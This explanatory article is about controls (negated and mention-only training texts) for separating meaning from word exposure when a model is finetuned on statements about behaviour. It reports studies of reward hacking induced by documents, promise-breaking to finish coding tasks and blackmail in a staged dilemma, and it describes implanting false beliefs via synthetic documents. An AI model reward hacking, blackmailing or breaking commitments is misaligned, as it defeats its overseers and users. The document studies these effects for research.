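# Negated-statement and word-association controls in finetuning on declarative text

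## What is at issue when a model is trained on statements about behaviour?

Language models can change their behaviour after training on text that only describes the behaviour. In an early example, *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented chatbots. One of these chatbots, Pangolin, answers in German, but the training text contained no German replies. The researchers then gave the model an English question to answer as Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German.

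A model that passes such a test may have learned the fact in the sentence, or it may have learned only that "Pangolin" and "German" go together. If it learned only the association, training on "Pangolin never answers in German" might have had the same effect. Two kinds of control text help distinguish these possibilities. One denies the behaviour, and the other uses the same words without asserting anything about it.

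### Training on text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe pretraining as the repetition of this prediction over vast amounts of text. At each position the training procedure computes a loss,

−log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

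where wᵢ is the token that actually came next and the tokens after the bar are everything before it. If the model gave "German" a probability of 0.01 and "German" came next, the loss is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, in whatever direction lowers the loss.

That formula treats true and false sentences the same way. A model picks up knowledge of the world because knowledge helps prediction, but loose associations help too. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model that is trained repeatedly on "The professor said that he" and comes to link professors only with male pronouns, although no sentence claimed that professors are men.

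Finetuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller, chosen body of text. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights. If a user tells the model to answer in German, the instruction is in the prompt. A prompt that only names Pangolin contains no such instruction, so whatever makes the model answer in German must be in the weights.

Finetuning text can demonstrate a behaviour, as when a user asks the chatbot Pangolin how it is and the reply is in German. Declarative text instead states facts about a behaviour, or about the world, without showing the behaviour. Demonstrations work because the model practises the kind of output that the test calls for. With declarative text, the model practises writing English sentences about a chatbot that speaks German. It could learn those sentences perfectly and still produce more of them when asked to reply as Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues'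 grading instructions include a similar sample reply, in which a chatbot that should give wrong answers says that its programming makes it give wrong answers.

A model therefore needs an extra step to get from the description to the behaviour. Berglund and colleagues studied this step as out-of-context reasoning, the use of information from training that does not appear in the prompt. Evans (2026), in the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, limits the term to conclusions that require non-trivial reasoning, where the reasoning does not appear in the model's input or output. Evans also acknowledges that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or had memorised the answer.

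### The chatbot-description experiment

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. In the first version of the experiment, they wrote one sentence about each chatbot and finetuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, on 300 copies of each sentence. They then asked 100 questions per chatbot, using prompts that named the chatbot but didn't mention its task. The model got at most 6% right, compared with 2% before finetuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading.

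Rewording the descriptions changed the result. The researchers had ChatGPT write 300 versions of each description (one was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin") and checked by hand that none contained an example of the task. Training on these versions without any demonstrations raised accuracy to 17%. Training on demonstrations of other chatbots' tasks without the rewordings gave about 0%, no better than the untrained model's 2%. Training on both, with 300 rewordings per chatbot and 50 demonstrations for each of three extra chatbots that were not tested, raised average accuracy on the standard prompt to 37%.

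That average covers very uneven results. The scores below are for the 175-billion-weight model with rewordings and extra demonstrations.

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" to everything | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's international calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Names the sentiment of the input | 10% |
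| Kakapo | Extracts the name from the input | 10% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |

Pangolin, the standard example of the design, is thus one of its failures. In a harder variant, the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for instance by its maker, so the model had to connect two training documents. With one wording of that prompt, GPT-3 models did answer most questions in German. Quokka's perfect score is less impressive because the description contains the required reply word for word. Raccoon and Aardvark are better evidence, because no description contained an antonym or a calling code and the model had to supply them from what it already knew.

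A follow-up experiment on a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, included a control. The researchers finetuned one model on text that included the Pangolin descriptions and another on a version without them. They then trained both models by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of replies that score well more likely. The models had to write film reviews as Pangolin, and a review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 more if it was in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 training steps, the model finetuned on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time and earned 9.16 points on average. The other model never found the German bonus and stayed below 1 point.

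So the descriptions caused the difference, but the control removed the claim, the pairing of the two words and the extra exposure to "German" all at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. The rewordings have the same problem. The researchers had ChatGPT write them, required every version to contain certain phrases, such as "German", and threw out any that didn't, so 300 rewordings of a fact also repeat its key words 300 times.

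These results are from 2023, on models far weaker than current ones, as Evans points out in the primer. The experiments are now useful mainly for their design.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Later researchers took rewording much further. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes a large collection of articles, papers and posts that all treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers then train a model further on that collection as if it were ordinary pretraining text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) describes the procedure in detail. One of the false claims used for training was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F).

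The researchers begin with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model uses this description to propose types of document, such as textbooks or news articles, and then ideas for particular documents of each type. It writes each document, criticises it and revises it. The researchers put a short marker in front of every synthetic document, exclude the marker from the loss, and mix in ordinary web pages. Without these two precautions, the finished model tends to bring up the implanted claim in response to unrelated questions. They then finetune a model with the usual next-token loss on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The resulting models often acted on the implanted claim in tasks only indirectly related to it, though claims that flatly contradict basic science were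 implanted less robustly.

The same method also works with claims about the model itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses it to get a model to put a specific marker in its outputs. For each key fact, the pipeline generates 75 document types, 40 ideas per type and 1 to 10 documents per idea, for a total of 3,000 to 30,000 documents.

AI companies also use the method on models they release. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models on synthetic documents about the principles it wants them to follow, alongside demonstrations and reinforcement learning. In one experiment, training on such documents together with fictional stories cut a model's blackmail rate in a staged dilemma from 65% to 19%. The stories show AI characters behaving well, so the training was not purely declarative.

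If descriptions can shape a model in this way, it matters whether a warning about bad behaviour, or a denial of it, pushes the model towards that behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues designed their experiment in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* with this in mind. They wrote one set of documents in which Claude often reward hacks, meaning that it earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and another in which it never does. The key words are about equally frequent in both sets.

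### Three explanations of a shift

Suppose a model starts to answer in German after finetuning on sentences about Pangolin. The obvious explanation is that it learned the stated fact. The effect should then depend heavily on polarity, meaning whether a sentence affirms or denies the behaviour. Text that affirms it (the affirmed condition) should produce German, while text that denies it (the negated condition) should produce no more German than before, and possibly less.

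Another explanation is that the model learned to associate the subject with the behaviour and ignored the "not". "Pangolin answers in German" and "Pangolin never answers in German" both contain "Pangolin" and "German", so training on either sentence may strengthen the link between them. A study of a very small model gives this explanation some support. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analysed a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the network used in current language models. It quickly learned to associate facts with implications, whether the connection was causal or a coincidence in the data.

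The shift might also come from exposure to the words alone. A model that has just been finetuned on hundreds of sentences containing "German" may give German a higher probability whichever chatbot the prompt names. This is called priming, a rise in the probability of a word or idea after exposure to it, regardless of what the text asserted. A mention-only condition measures how much of the shift exposure can produce by training the model on text that contains the same key words but neither asserts nor denies the claim.

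More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model could learn the fact and also become slightly more likely to produce German in general, so the sizes of the shifts under the different conditions are as informative as their presence.

### Recall and direct reshaping

A further question is how the training affects the model's answers. Meinke and Evans (2023) describe two possibilities in the introduction to *Tell, Don't Show*, whose experiments set stated facts against patterns in demonstrations. The reasoning may happen at inference, while the model is producing its answer, or earlier, during finetuning.

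The first possibility is the recall account, in which the model stores the stated fact and uses it when it answers. Given a question about the weather and the name Pangolin, it retrieves "Pangolin answers in German" from its weights and replies in German, without writing the fact out. Evans gives an example of such silent reasoning, in which a model asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born can reply "Camilo José Cela" at once, presumably by combining two stored facts in one pass through the network. To answer as Pangolin in this way, a model must retrieve the description and then act on it, and Berglund and colleagues measured these abilities separately. Even their smallest models learned to recite a chatbot's description in response to an unfamiliar prompt. Acting on descriptions was harder, and larger models did it better. Being able to recite a description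 when asked does not show that a model retrieves it when it acts.

On the direct-reshaping account, the weight updates themselves change the behaviour, without the model retrieving a stored fact afterwards. This goes further than Meinke and Evans's second possibility, in which the model works out conclusions during finetuning but still retrieves them later. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, show what direct reshaping could look like. They finetuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on several out-of-context tasks and examined what the finetuning had added to the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. The additions lay almost entirely along a single direction, both on training examples and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In effect, the finetuning had installed a steering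 vector, a fixed direction that shifts behaviour when added to the activations. In a model trained to choose safe options over risky ones, the direction corresponded to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Training only a steering vector reproduced several of the effects. The equivalent for Pangolin would be a shift towards German that the name triggers without the model retrieving any sentence about Pangolin. This is an extrapolation, because none of the tasks that Wang and colleagues studied used descriptions of a chatbot's behaviour.

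## How do negated and mention-only training texts separate meaning from word exposure?

In a full version of the test, researchers finetune four copies of the same model, each on a different body of text (an arm of the experiment). They then ask all four the same English questions under the name Pangolin and count the replies in German. The sample passages below are invented.

| Arm | Sample passage |
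|---|---|
| Baseline | Reviewers tried a rival chatbot for a week. It answers quickly, they reported, and customers will find a short manual on its website. |
| Affirmed | Reviewers tried the chatbot Pangolin for a week. Pangolin always answers in German, they reported, and customers will see German in every reply. |
| Negated | Reviewers tried the chatbot Pangolin for a week. Pangolin never answers in German, they reported, and customers will see German in no reply. |
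| Mention-only | Reviewers tried the chatbot Pangolin for a week. Pangolin answers quickly, they reported. The same magazine reviews German cars and prints German recipes. |

Each passage has 23 words. The affirmed and negated passages both link Pangolin with German and differ in only two words. The mention-only passage contains "Pangolin" and "German" just as often but uses "German" to describe cars and recipes.

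Researchers finetune the baseline copy too, because any finetuning can change how a model replies. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained models on documents about why people use AI assistants. Some of the models later produced document-style text when a simulation called for a decision. In a separate experiment, the researchers used models finetuned only on ordinary web text as the baseline. Meinke and Evans trained on both demonstrations and statements, and used a model trained only on the demonstrations as their baseline.

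### Matching the texts

The arms should differ as little as possible except in what they state about Pangolin. If the affirmed texts were mostly news articles and the negated ones mostly forum posts, the difference in results could come from the genre.

Kumar and colleagues' method is a good model for this. They created four sets of documents in which people mostly use AI to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate goals, or simply to finish a task. For each scenario, a language model drafted an outline with one blank for the user's purpose, then wrote four documents from it. The four documents had the same type, target length, date and cast of names. If one failed a quality check, the researchers threw out all four. Each final set had 12,358 training documents and between 10.66 and 11.07 million words.

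The shared names solved a problem from a pilot run, in which one invented person appeared in more than half of all documents. If a stock character like this appeared in only one arm, that would be another difference between the arms. For Pangolin, the blank in the outline would hold either the claim or its denial.

Equal counts of the key words aren't quite enough, because a word's effect depends on its context. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* that the less probable a key word was in its context before training, the more the model later used it elsewhere. "German" may be less probable after "Pangolin always answers in" than in a sentence about cars. Researchers could generate more mention-only passages than they need and keep those where the key word is about as probable as in the affirmed ones. *From Training Exposure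 to Membership Evidence* (2026) does something similar with whole documents. It pairs texts of similar length and similar difficulty for the untrained model, then randomly selects one of each pair for training.

The four arms also need the same number of distinct tokens as well as the same number of training steps. If only the steps match, a model with a larger corpus trains on more distinct sentences, while a model with a smaller one repeats the same sentences more often. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) includes a control that gives two models the same number of steps on corpora of different sizes. One model went through the larger corpus only 2.91 times, while the other went through the smaller corpus 4 times.

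### The arithmetic

Let a, n and m be the shifts from baseline, in percentage points, after training on affirmed, negated and mention-only text. Suppose that three influences simply add up. Word exposure (W) acts in all three arms. The unsigned pairing (U) is a link between Pangolin and German that forms whether the sentence affirms or denies it. Polarity (P) pushes the rate up in the affirmed arm and down by the same amount in the negated arm. Then:

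a = W + U + P

n = W + U − P

m = W

The part that both polarities share is (a + n)/2 = W + U, and the part that depends on polarity is (a − n)/2 = P. Subtracting m from the shared part leaves U.

In an invented example, the baseline model replies in German 10% of the time, the affirmed model 30%, the negated model 18% and the mention-only model 14%. The shifts from baseline are 20, 8 and 4 percentage points. The shared part is (20 + 8)/2 = 14 points and the polarity part is (20 − 8)/2 = 6. Word exposure accounts for 4 of the 14 shared points, leaving 10 for the unsigned pairing.

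An experiment with only the baseline and affirmed arms would have led readers to attribute all 20 points to the stated fact. In this example, whether the statement is affirmed or denied accounts for 6 of those points. The negated model answers in German less often than the affirmed one, but more often than a model that never read about Pangolin.

The mention-only arm distinguishes a model that ignores "not" from one that is merely primed by the words, since the two look identical in the other arms. The next table gives invented results for three extreme cases, again with a baseline of 10%.

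| Only influence at work | Affirmed | Negated | Mention-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word exposure | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pairing that ignores "not" | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Polarity | 20% | 0% | 10% |

A model that ignores "not" has still learned something about Pangolin in particular, whereas a primed model has only become more likely to produce German. Even recent models may ignore "not", at least when the word is in the prompt. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that models gave the same answer to a question and its negated version in 37–71% of cases, for instance by naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain.

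The test questions can provide a second measure of word exposure. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a check of whether models that have learned an invented cure for an invented disease also accept it as a cure for malaria. The equivalent here is to ask the affirmed model questions under another chatbot's name. If it replies in German 14% of the time as Quokka, that agrees with the mention-only arm. A rate of 25% would mean that the affirmed text has spread German well beyond Pangolin and that the 4-point estimate of word exposure is too low.

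### Where the arithmetic can fail

These three equations have a solution for any three shifts, so the fit is not evidence that the effects add up. Researchers could test this by training a fifth copy of the model on a half-and-half mixture of affirmed and negated documents. If the effects add up and grow in proportion to the amount of text, the polarity parts cancel and the model should reply in German 24% of the time.

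Effects often don't grow in proportion to the dose, though. Kumar and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and varied the share of documents about exploitative users. Models endorsed the documents' view of users 13.3% of the time with no such documents and 64.4% of the time with 1%, so raising the share to 100% could add at most 35.6 points. Once a model is that close to saturation, half the affirmed documents may have nearly the full effect. It is safer to compare the arms at several doses, including some where the effect is still growing.

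A 10-point increase doubles a rate of 10% but raises a rate of 50% by only a fifth, so researchers often use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate. In log-odds, the shifts in the worked example are 1.35, 0.68 and 0.38, which makes word exposure 0.38, unsigned pairing 0.63 and polarity 0.33. Polarity is now slightly smaller than word exposure, although it was larger in percentage points. Because that ranking depends on the scale, only the large component in this example, unsigned pairing, is a safe finding.

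Pangolin is a poor subject for this design because chatbots hardly ever answer English questions in German, which leaves negated text almost no room to lower the rate. Suppose the baseline is 0% and a model understands both affirmed and negated sentences perfectly. It answers in German 60% of the time after affirmed text and 0% of the time after negated or mention-only text. The formulas then give 30 points of polarity and 30 points of unsigned pairing, even though the model never ignored a negation.

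Log-odds only partly solve this, because a rate of exactly zero has no finite log-odds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) handles zero rates by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. Zero German replies to 100 questions then becomes a rate of about 1%, and zero to 1,000 questions becomes about 0.1%. The number of questions alone makes the log-odds differ by 2.3, which is more than any shift in the worked example.

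A better remedy is to choose a behaviour that has two common options. Højmark and colleagues used habits of Python programmers, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. If the baseline rate is near 50%, finetuning can raise or lower it. The denial is also as informative as the claim, since a programmer who never uses double quotation marks must use single ones. "Never answers in German" allows any other language, so there is no reason to expect it to change behaviour as much as "always answers in German".

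Real shifts can be very lopsided. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with added documents about AI systems that behave badly or well. The baseline model chose the harmful option in 45% of test scenarios. Documents about bad behaviour raised this to 51%, and documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%. The two sets of documents make opposite claims rather than a claim and its denial, but the same formulas apply and give a shared part of −15 points and an opposed part of 21 points.

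Any discussion of such dilemmas may have made the models behave better, but the baseline model had already been trained on a lot of web text about bad AI, so adding more may have had little effect. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on web text with most of the discussion of AI filtered out, and it chose the harmful option 31% of the time. Measured against that model, the shared part is only −1 point, while the opposed part is still 21 points. The filtered model isn't a matched baseline, because the other models were trained on unfiltered text, but the comparison shows how much the shared part depends on the choice of baseline. In the four-arm design, the baseline cancels out of both the unsigned pairing and the polarity part, so a bad baseline distorts only the estimate of word exposure.

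Højmark and colleagues found that two opposing sets of documents shifted a model's behavior in the same direction. They finetuned versions of OpenAI's o3 on documents saying that the automated grader used in training rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the other way round. They then tested whether the model would break a promise in order to finish a coding task. An early version did so 40% of the time after one set and 24% after the other, both well below its rate before finetuning. The researchers suspect that the repeated mentions of honesty made it more salient, regardless of who was said to want it. A mention-only arm could have tested this.

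An article that only denies something is hard to write. A writer who says that Pangolin never answers in German will soon add that it answers in English, and that positive claim could lower the rate of German by itself. The estimate of the polarity part would then be too large. Hu and colleagues' documents, in which Claude never reward hacks, have this problem because they also describe Claude as following the user's intent. Kumar and colleagues dealt with the reverse case by banning phrases such as "rather than X" from all their documents and having a language model remove them from every draft. A negated arm needs the opposite filter, one that removes every statement of what Pangolin does instead.

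Mention-only text can also teach a model to link the two words. In the sample passage above, "Pangolin" and "German" are only a sentence apart, which might be enough for a model to associate them. The estimated effect of word exposure would then include some effect of the pairing. Putting the two words in separate documents prevents this, but makes the documents less like those in the other arms.

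Training on thousands of sentences containing "never" might make a model's tone more negative about everything. Kumar and colleagues had a similar concern because their documents about exploitative users were unpleasant to read. They trained control models on stories of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault. These models described users as manipulative in 4% of cases, against 36% for the model trained on the exploitative documents, so negative tone alone did not explain the result.

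If the negated model behaves like the baseline, it may have interpreted the denial correctly, or it may have learned nothing from the documents. Asking it directly what language Pangolin uses helps distinguish these cases. But Højmark and colleagues found that models could answer such questions and still fail to use the information in a task, so a correct answer doesn't settle why the negated model matches the baseline.

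Two training runs on the same text give somewhat different models, because the random seed changes details such as the order of the documents. Suppose this alone makes the rate of German vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each arm has three runs. In the worked example, the estimates with their standard errors would be about 4 ± 4.1 points for word exposure, 10 ± 3.5 for unsigned pairing and 6 ± 2.0 for polarity. Three runs per arm would therefore be enough to detect the effect of polarity but not that of word exposure.

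Kumar and colleagues trained three models per condition. Tice and colleagues could not repeat their training runs because each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Their error bars cover only different wordings of the test prompt, so they can look reassuringly small while leaving out the variation between training runs.

### Variants of the control texts

Further arms can take the components apart. Each variant in the table changes one feature of the text.

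| Variant | Change to the text | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | Scramble the words within each sentence | Nearness of the key words, without a statement |
| Redrawn words | Swap each content word for another of the same part of speech from the corpus | Word counts and grammar, without the pairing |
| Synonyms | Write "the language of Berlin" for "German" | The claim, without the key word |
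| Denied antonym | Write "never informal" for "always formal" | Meaning, set against word exposure |
| Other subject | Write that Quokka never answers in French | The general effect of reading denials |
| Positive alternative | Write that Pangolin always answers in English | The claim that a denial may bring with it |

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of how closely small language models resemble brain data, tests the first two changes separately and together. One model is trained on intact text, one on shuffled sentences, one on sentences with redrawn words, and one on text with both changes. For Pangolin, shuffling keeps "Pangolin", "German" and "never" close together but destroys the sentence that joins them. If shuffled affirmed text and shuffled negated text still had different effects, the word "never" would have an effect that doesn't depend on grammar. Redrawing the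 words is an easy way to generate mention-only text automatically, though much of the result is nonsense. Sun and colleagues also included scrambled text in their study of priming.

Meinke and Evans used synonyms to test whether the effect depends on the exact word. If the shift remains after the substitution, it can't come from repeating "German", but it could still come from a looser association, since "Berlin" and "German" are closely linked in any model.

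Effects of training on denied antonyms are harder to attribute to word exposure. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, built a training corpus from ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad", with as many "is not" sentences as "is" sentences. A subject that is good is also "not bad", so true statements about it contain both words. A similar test of a chatbot's style would compare training on "Pangolin is always formal" with training on "Pangolin is never informal". The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, so a model that learned the meaning should become more formal after either. A model that learned only the words, or linked "Pangolin" with "informal" and ignored "never", should become less formal after the second.

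## Why might training teach a model the words of a sentence but not its “not”?

Both controls have an older form that involves no finetuning. Kassner and Schütze applied them to prompts for BERT and other models from 2018 and 2019 that predict a missing word. They took factual statements such as "Birds can ___" and either inserted a negation, as in "Birds cannot ___", or put a stray word in front, which they called a misprime, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". The misprime asserts nothing, so it serves the same purpose as a mention-only text.

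BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT versions tested, gave "fly" a probability of about 61% after "Birds can" and 74% after "Birds cannot". The misprime raised the probability of "talk" from about 6% to 82%.

The researchers measured the effect of negation across 42,867 facts by comparing how a model ranked the candidate words for the original sentence and for the negated one. A rank correlation of 100% means the order stayed the same. Most correlations were above 85%, though BERT-large's was as low as 47% on one group of facts. The top word was less stable than the overall ranking, and BERT-large kept the same first choice in at most 54% of cases in any group.

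A high correlation would mean little if any two similar questions produced one, so the researchers also swapped the subject, for instance asking about Newton's birthplace instead of Einstein's. Swapping the subject changed the ranking significantly more than adding "not" did in all but two groups of facts.

For the misprimes, they used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on 7,034 facts from Wikidata and on 386 birthplaces.

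| Stray word | Example | Wikidata facts | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___ | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| Right answer to another question of the same kind | Somalia? Munich is located in ___ | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| Wrong answer that the model had ranked highly | Prussia? Munich is located in ___ | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same, then 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? "This is great." […] Munich is located in ___ | 41.2 | 98.4 |

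The damage depended on how well the stray word fit the gap. A mention-only text therefore has to use the claim's own key word, because an arbitrary unusual word would understate the effect of exposure.

### A corpus with as many denials as claims

Denials are much rarer than claims in ordinary text, which might be why BERT handled them badly. Kassner and Schütze tested this by training a BERT model from scratch on their balanced corpus of opposites. The corpus described 200 subjects in ten groups, and subjects in the same group had the same properties. For 70% of the subjects, the training text contained all the true "is" and "is not" sentences. For the rest, it contained only one of the two types, and the researchers kept the other for the test.

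The model scored 0.9 on sentences it had seen, both affirmative and negative, but 0.2 on unseen ones. It could memorise negated sentences but couldn't infer "x is not bad" from "x is good", although the training text showed that pattern for 140 other subjects. The researchers then finetuned the model to label sentences as true or false, and it scored 1.0 on unseen sentences as well. The false sentences were true ones with a "not" added or removed, so a model that ignored "not" would have failed.

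This model learned language only from the corpus. A pretrained model might do better because it has already learned that "good" and "bad" are opposites. Still, the same network failed with one training objective and succeeded with the other. Kassner and Schütze suggest that the usual objective encourages a model to fill in a missing word with the one used in similar training sentences, and the sentence most similar to a denial is often the claim it denies.

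### What one training step does

This idea has an exact form in the last layer of the network. In a model of the GPT type, the earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The output layer has a list of the same length, W_v, for every token v in the vocabulary. As Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) set out in *Unintentional Unalignment*, the model scores each token by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This score, W_v · h, is the token's logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

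p(v | h) = exp(W_v · h) / Σᵤ exp(W_u · h)

Suppose that the token y comes next in the training text. The loss is −log p(y | h), and its gradient with respect to W_y is −(1 − p(y | h)) h. One training step of size η moves W_y in the opposite direction:

W_y → W_y + η(1 − p(y | h)) h

Now take another context, with hidden state h′, and suppose that only the output layer has changed. The logit of y in that context changes by

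η(1 − p(y | h)) h · h′.

The change is larger when y was less expected in training and when the two hidden states are more similar. The logit of every other token v falls by η p(v | h) h · h′, which is very little when thousands of tokens share the remaining probability.

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "The assistant never cheats", and its hidden states contain two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. The first number represents the subject and the second represents the word "never", so "The assistant" has the state (3, 0) and "The assistant never" has the state (3, 1). The step size is 0.1, and "cheats" starts with a probability of 1% after either phrase.

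The dot product of the two states is 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9. One training step on the denial raises the logit of "cheats" after "The assistant" by 0.1 × 0.99 × 9 = 0.89. This multiplies the word's odds by 2.4 and raises its probability from 1% to 2.4%. In the context the model trained on, the probability reaches 2.6%. A step on the claim "The assistant cheats" would have raised the probability after "The assistant" by the same amount as the denial did, because the dot product of (3, 0) with itself is also 9.

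The result depends on what "never" does to the hidden state.

| State for "The assistant never" | Dot product with (3, 0) | Change in logit | "cheats" after "The assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 9 | +0.89 | 2.4% |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| (−1, 3) | −3 | −0.30 | 0.7% |

Training on the denial lowers the probability of the denied word only if "never" rotates the state far enough to make the dot product negative. If "never" only adds a component to an otherwise unchanged state, training on the denial raises that probability.

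The denial also trains the model to expect "never" after "The assistant", which takes probability away from "cheats". This effect is small in the example, where one training step on "never" lowers the probability of "cheats" by about a fiftieth of its value if "never" also starts at 1%. Over many steps "never" could take up most of the probability in that position, but this would not help when the model has to act and "never" isn't a possible next word.

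Nothing else in the sentence penalises the model for expecting "cheats" in the wrong place. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *This is not a Dataset* that negation words do little to help predict the other words in a sentence, and that ordinary language-model training therefore provides only a weak signal about negation.

The same reasoning extends to the whole network. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) quotes a general formula by Ren and Sutherland in which a matrix called the neural tangent kernel replaces the dot product. The kernel measures how much changing the weights to fit one input also changes the output for another. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the kernel stays fairly stable during training, at least in an example with handwritten digits.

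Razin and colleagues found a case where training moved probability to a word with the opposite meaning because of the geometry of the output layer. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose sharply. The output layer holds a list of numbers for each word, and the DPO update follows the difference between the lists for "No" and "Never". Because the two words are similar, much of their shared meaning cancels out, and what remains can point towards "Yes". Ordinary finetuning doesn't subtract one word's list from another's, so it won't necessarily have this effect.

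### What the output layer leaves out

The calculation holds the hidden states fixed, but finetuning usually changes the earlier layers too, and those layers represent negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". The models preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one in only 45–58% of cases, compared with 92–97% when the prompt had no negation. Adding the negation moved the odds towards the correct answer in 95–98% of cases, but usually not far enough to change which answer the model preferred.

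The researchers traced the process in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Early layers carry information about "not" to the word it negates. Middle layers then build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". Later, some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, promote the words that usually go with the original phrase. Disabling the later attention layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69% across the six models. In saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, this accuracy fell steeply early in pretraining and then partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcut forms early.

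In a middle layer of Llama, adding a negation shifted the hidden state in roughly the same direction for different phrases. This resembles the state (3, 1) in the example, where "never" adds a component and leaves the rest unchanged. This evidence is only suggestive, because the formula uses last-layer hidden states.

The output-layer effect could explain why a model trained on denials mentions cheating more often. But a model that cheats on a coding task writes code, and the word "cheats" may not appear in it. For the model to cheat more often, training must also change something that writing about cheating and actually cheating have in common.

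### How recent models read "not"

Early GPT-style models had some of BERT's problems. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found in *Language models are not naysayers* that larger versions of GPT-Neo were more likely than smaller ones to complete a negated sentence with the answer to the affirmative version. The models repeated that answer far more often when the affirmative sentence came just before the negated one. On tests of reasoning with negation, only the latest instruction-tuned models, which are finetuned to follow users' requests, scored above chance.

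Models from 2026 still make such errors. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to a question and its negated version in 52% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40%, though neither is its maker's strongest model. Questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" are unusual, and a model may reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error. But models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. One would expect the opposite if they used their knowledge to rule the answer out.

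Yoon and colleagues' analysis of Google's Gemma 3 12B suggests that negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and promotes a stock alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" for capitals. One attention head normally directs about 36% of its attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". This fell to 9% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to a competing shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues stress that negation's effect is too weak. In both accounts, the model detects the "not" but still answers according to the usual association.

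Wording and context also affect how well models handle negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a prompt expressed the same negation with a prefix or with "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) found that models struggle to spot false statements in negated text.

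### Training methods aimed at negation

If the usual loss doesn't penalise a model for ignoring "not", one remedy is to add a loss that does. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) used unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of a chosen word. They gave BERT a sentence followed by its negation, such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___", and added the loss

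−log(1 − p("soul")).

The first sentence supplies the fact that the model should treat as true, and the method worked poorly without it. By the same calculation as before, this loss changes the logit of "soul" in another context by −η p("soul" | h) h · h′. It could therefore lower the probability the model gives the original fact, rather than raise it. To prevent this, the researchers added a second loss that kept BERT's predictions on affirmative sentences close to what they had been.

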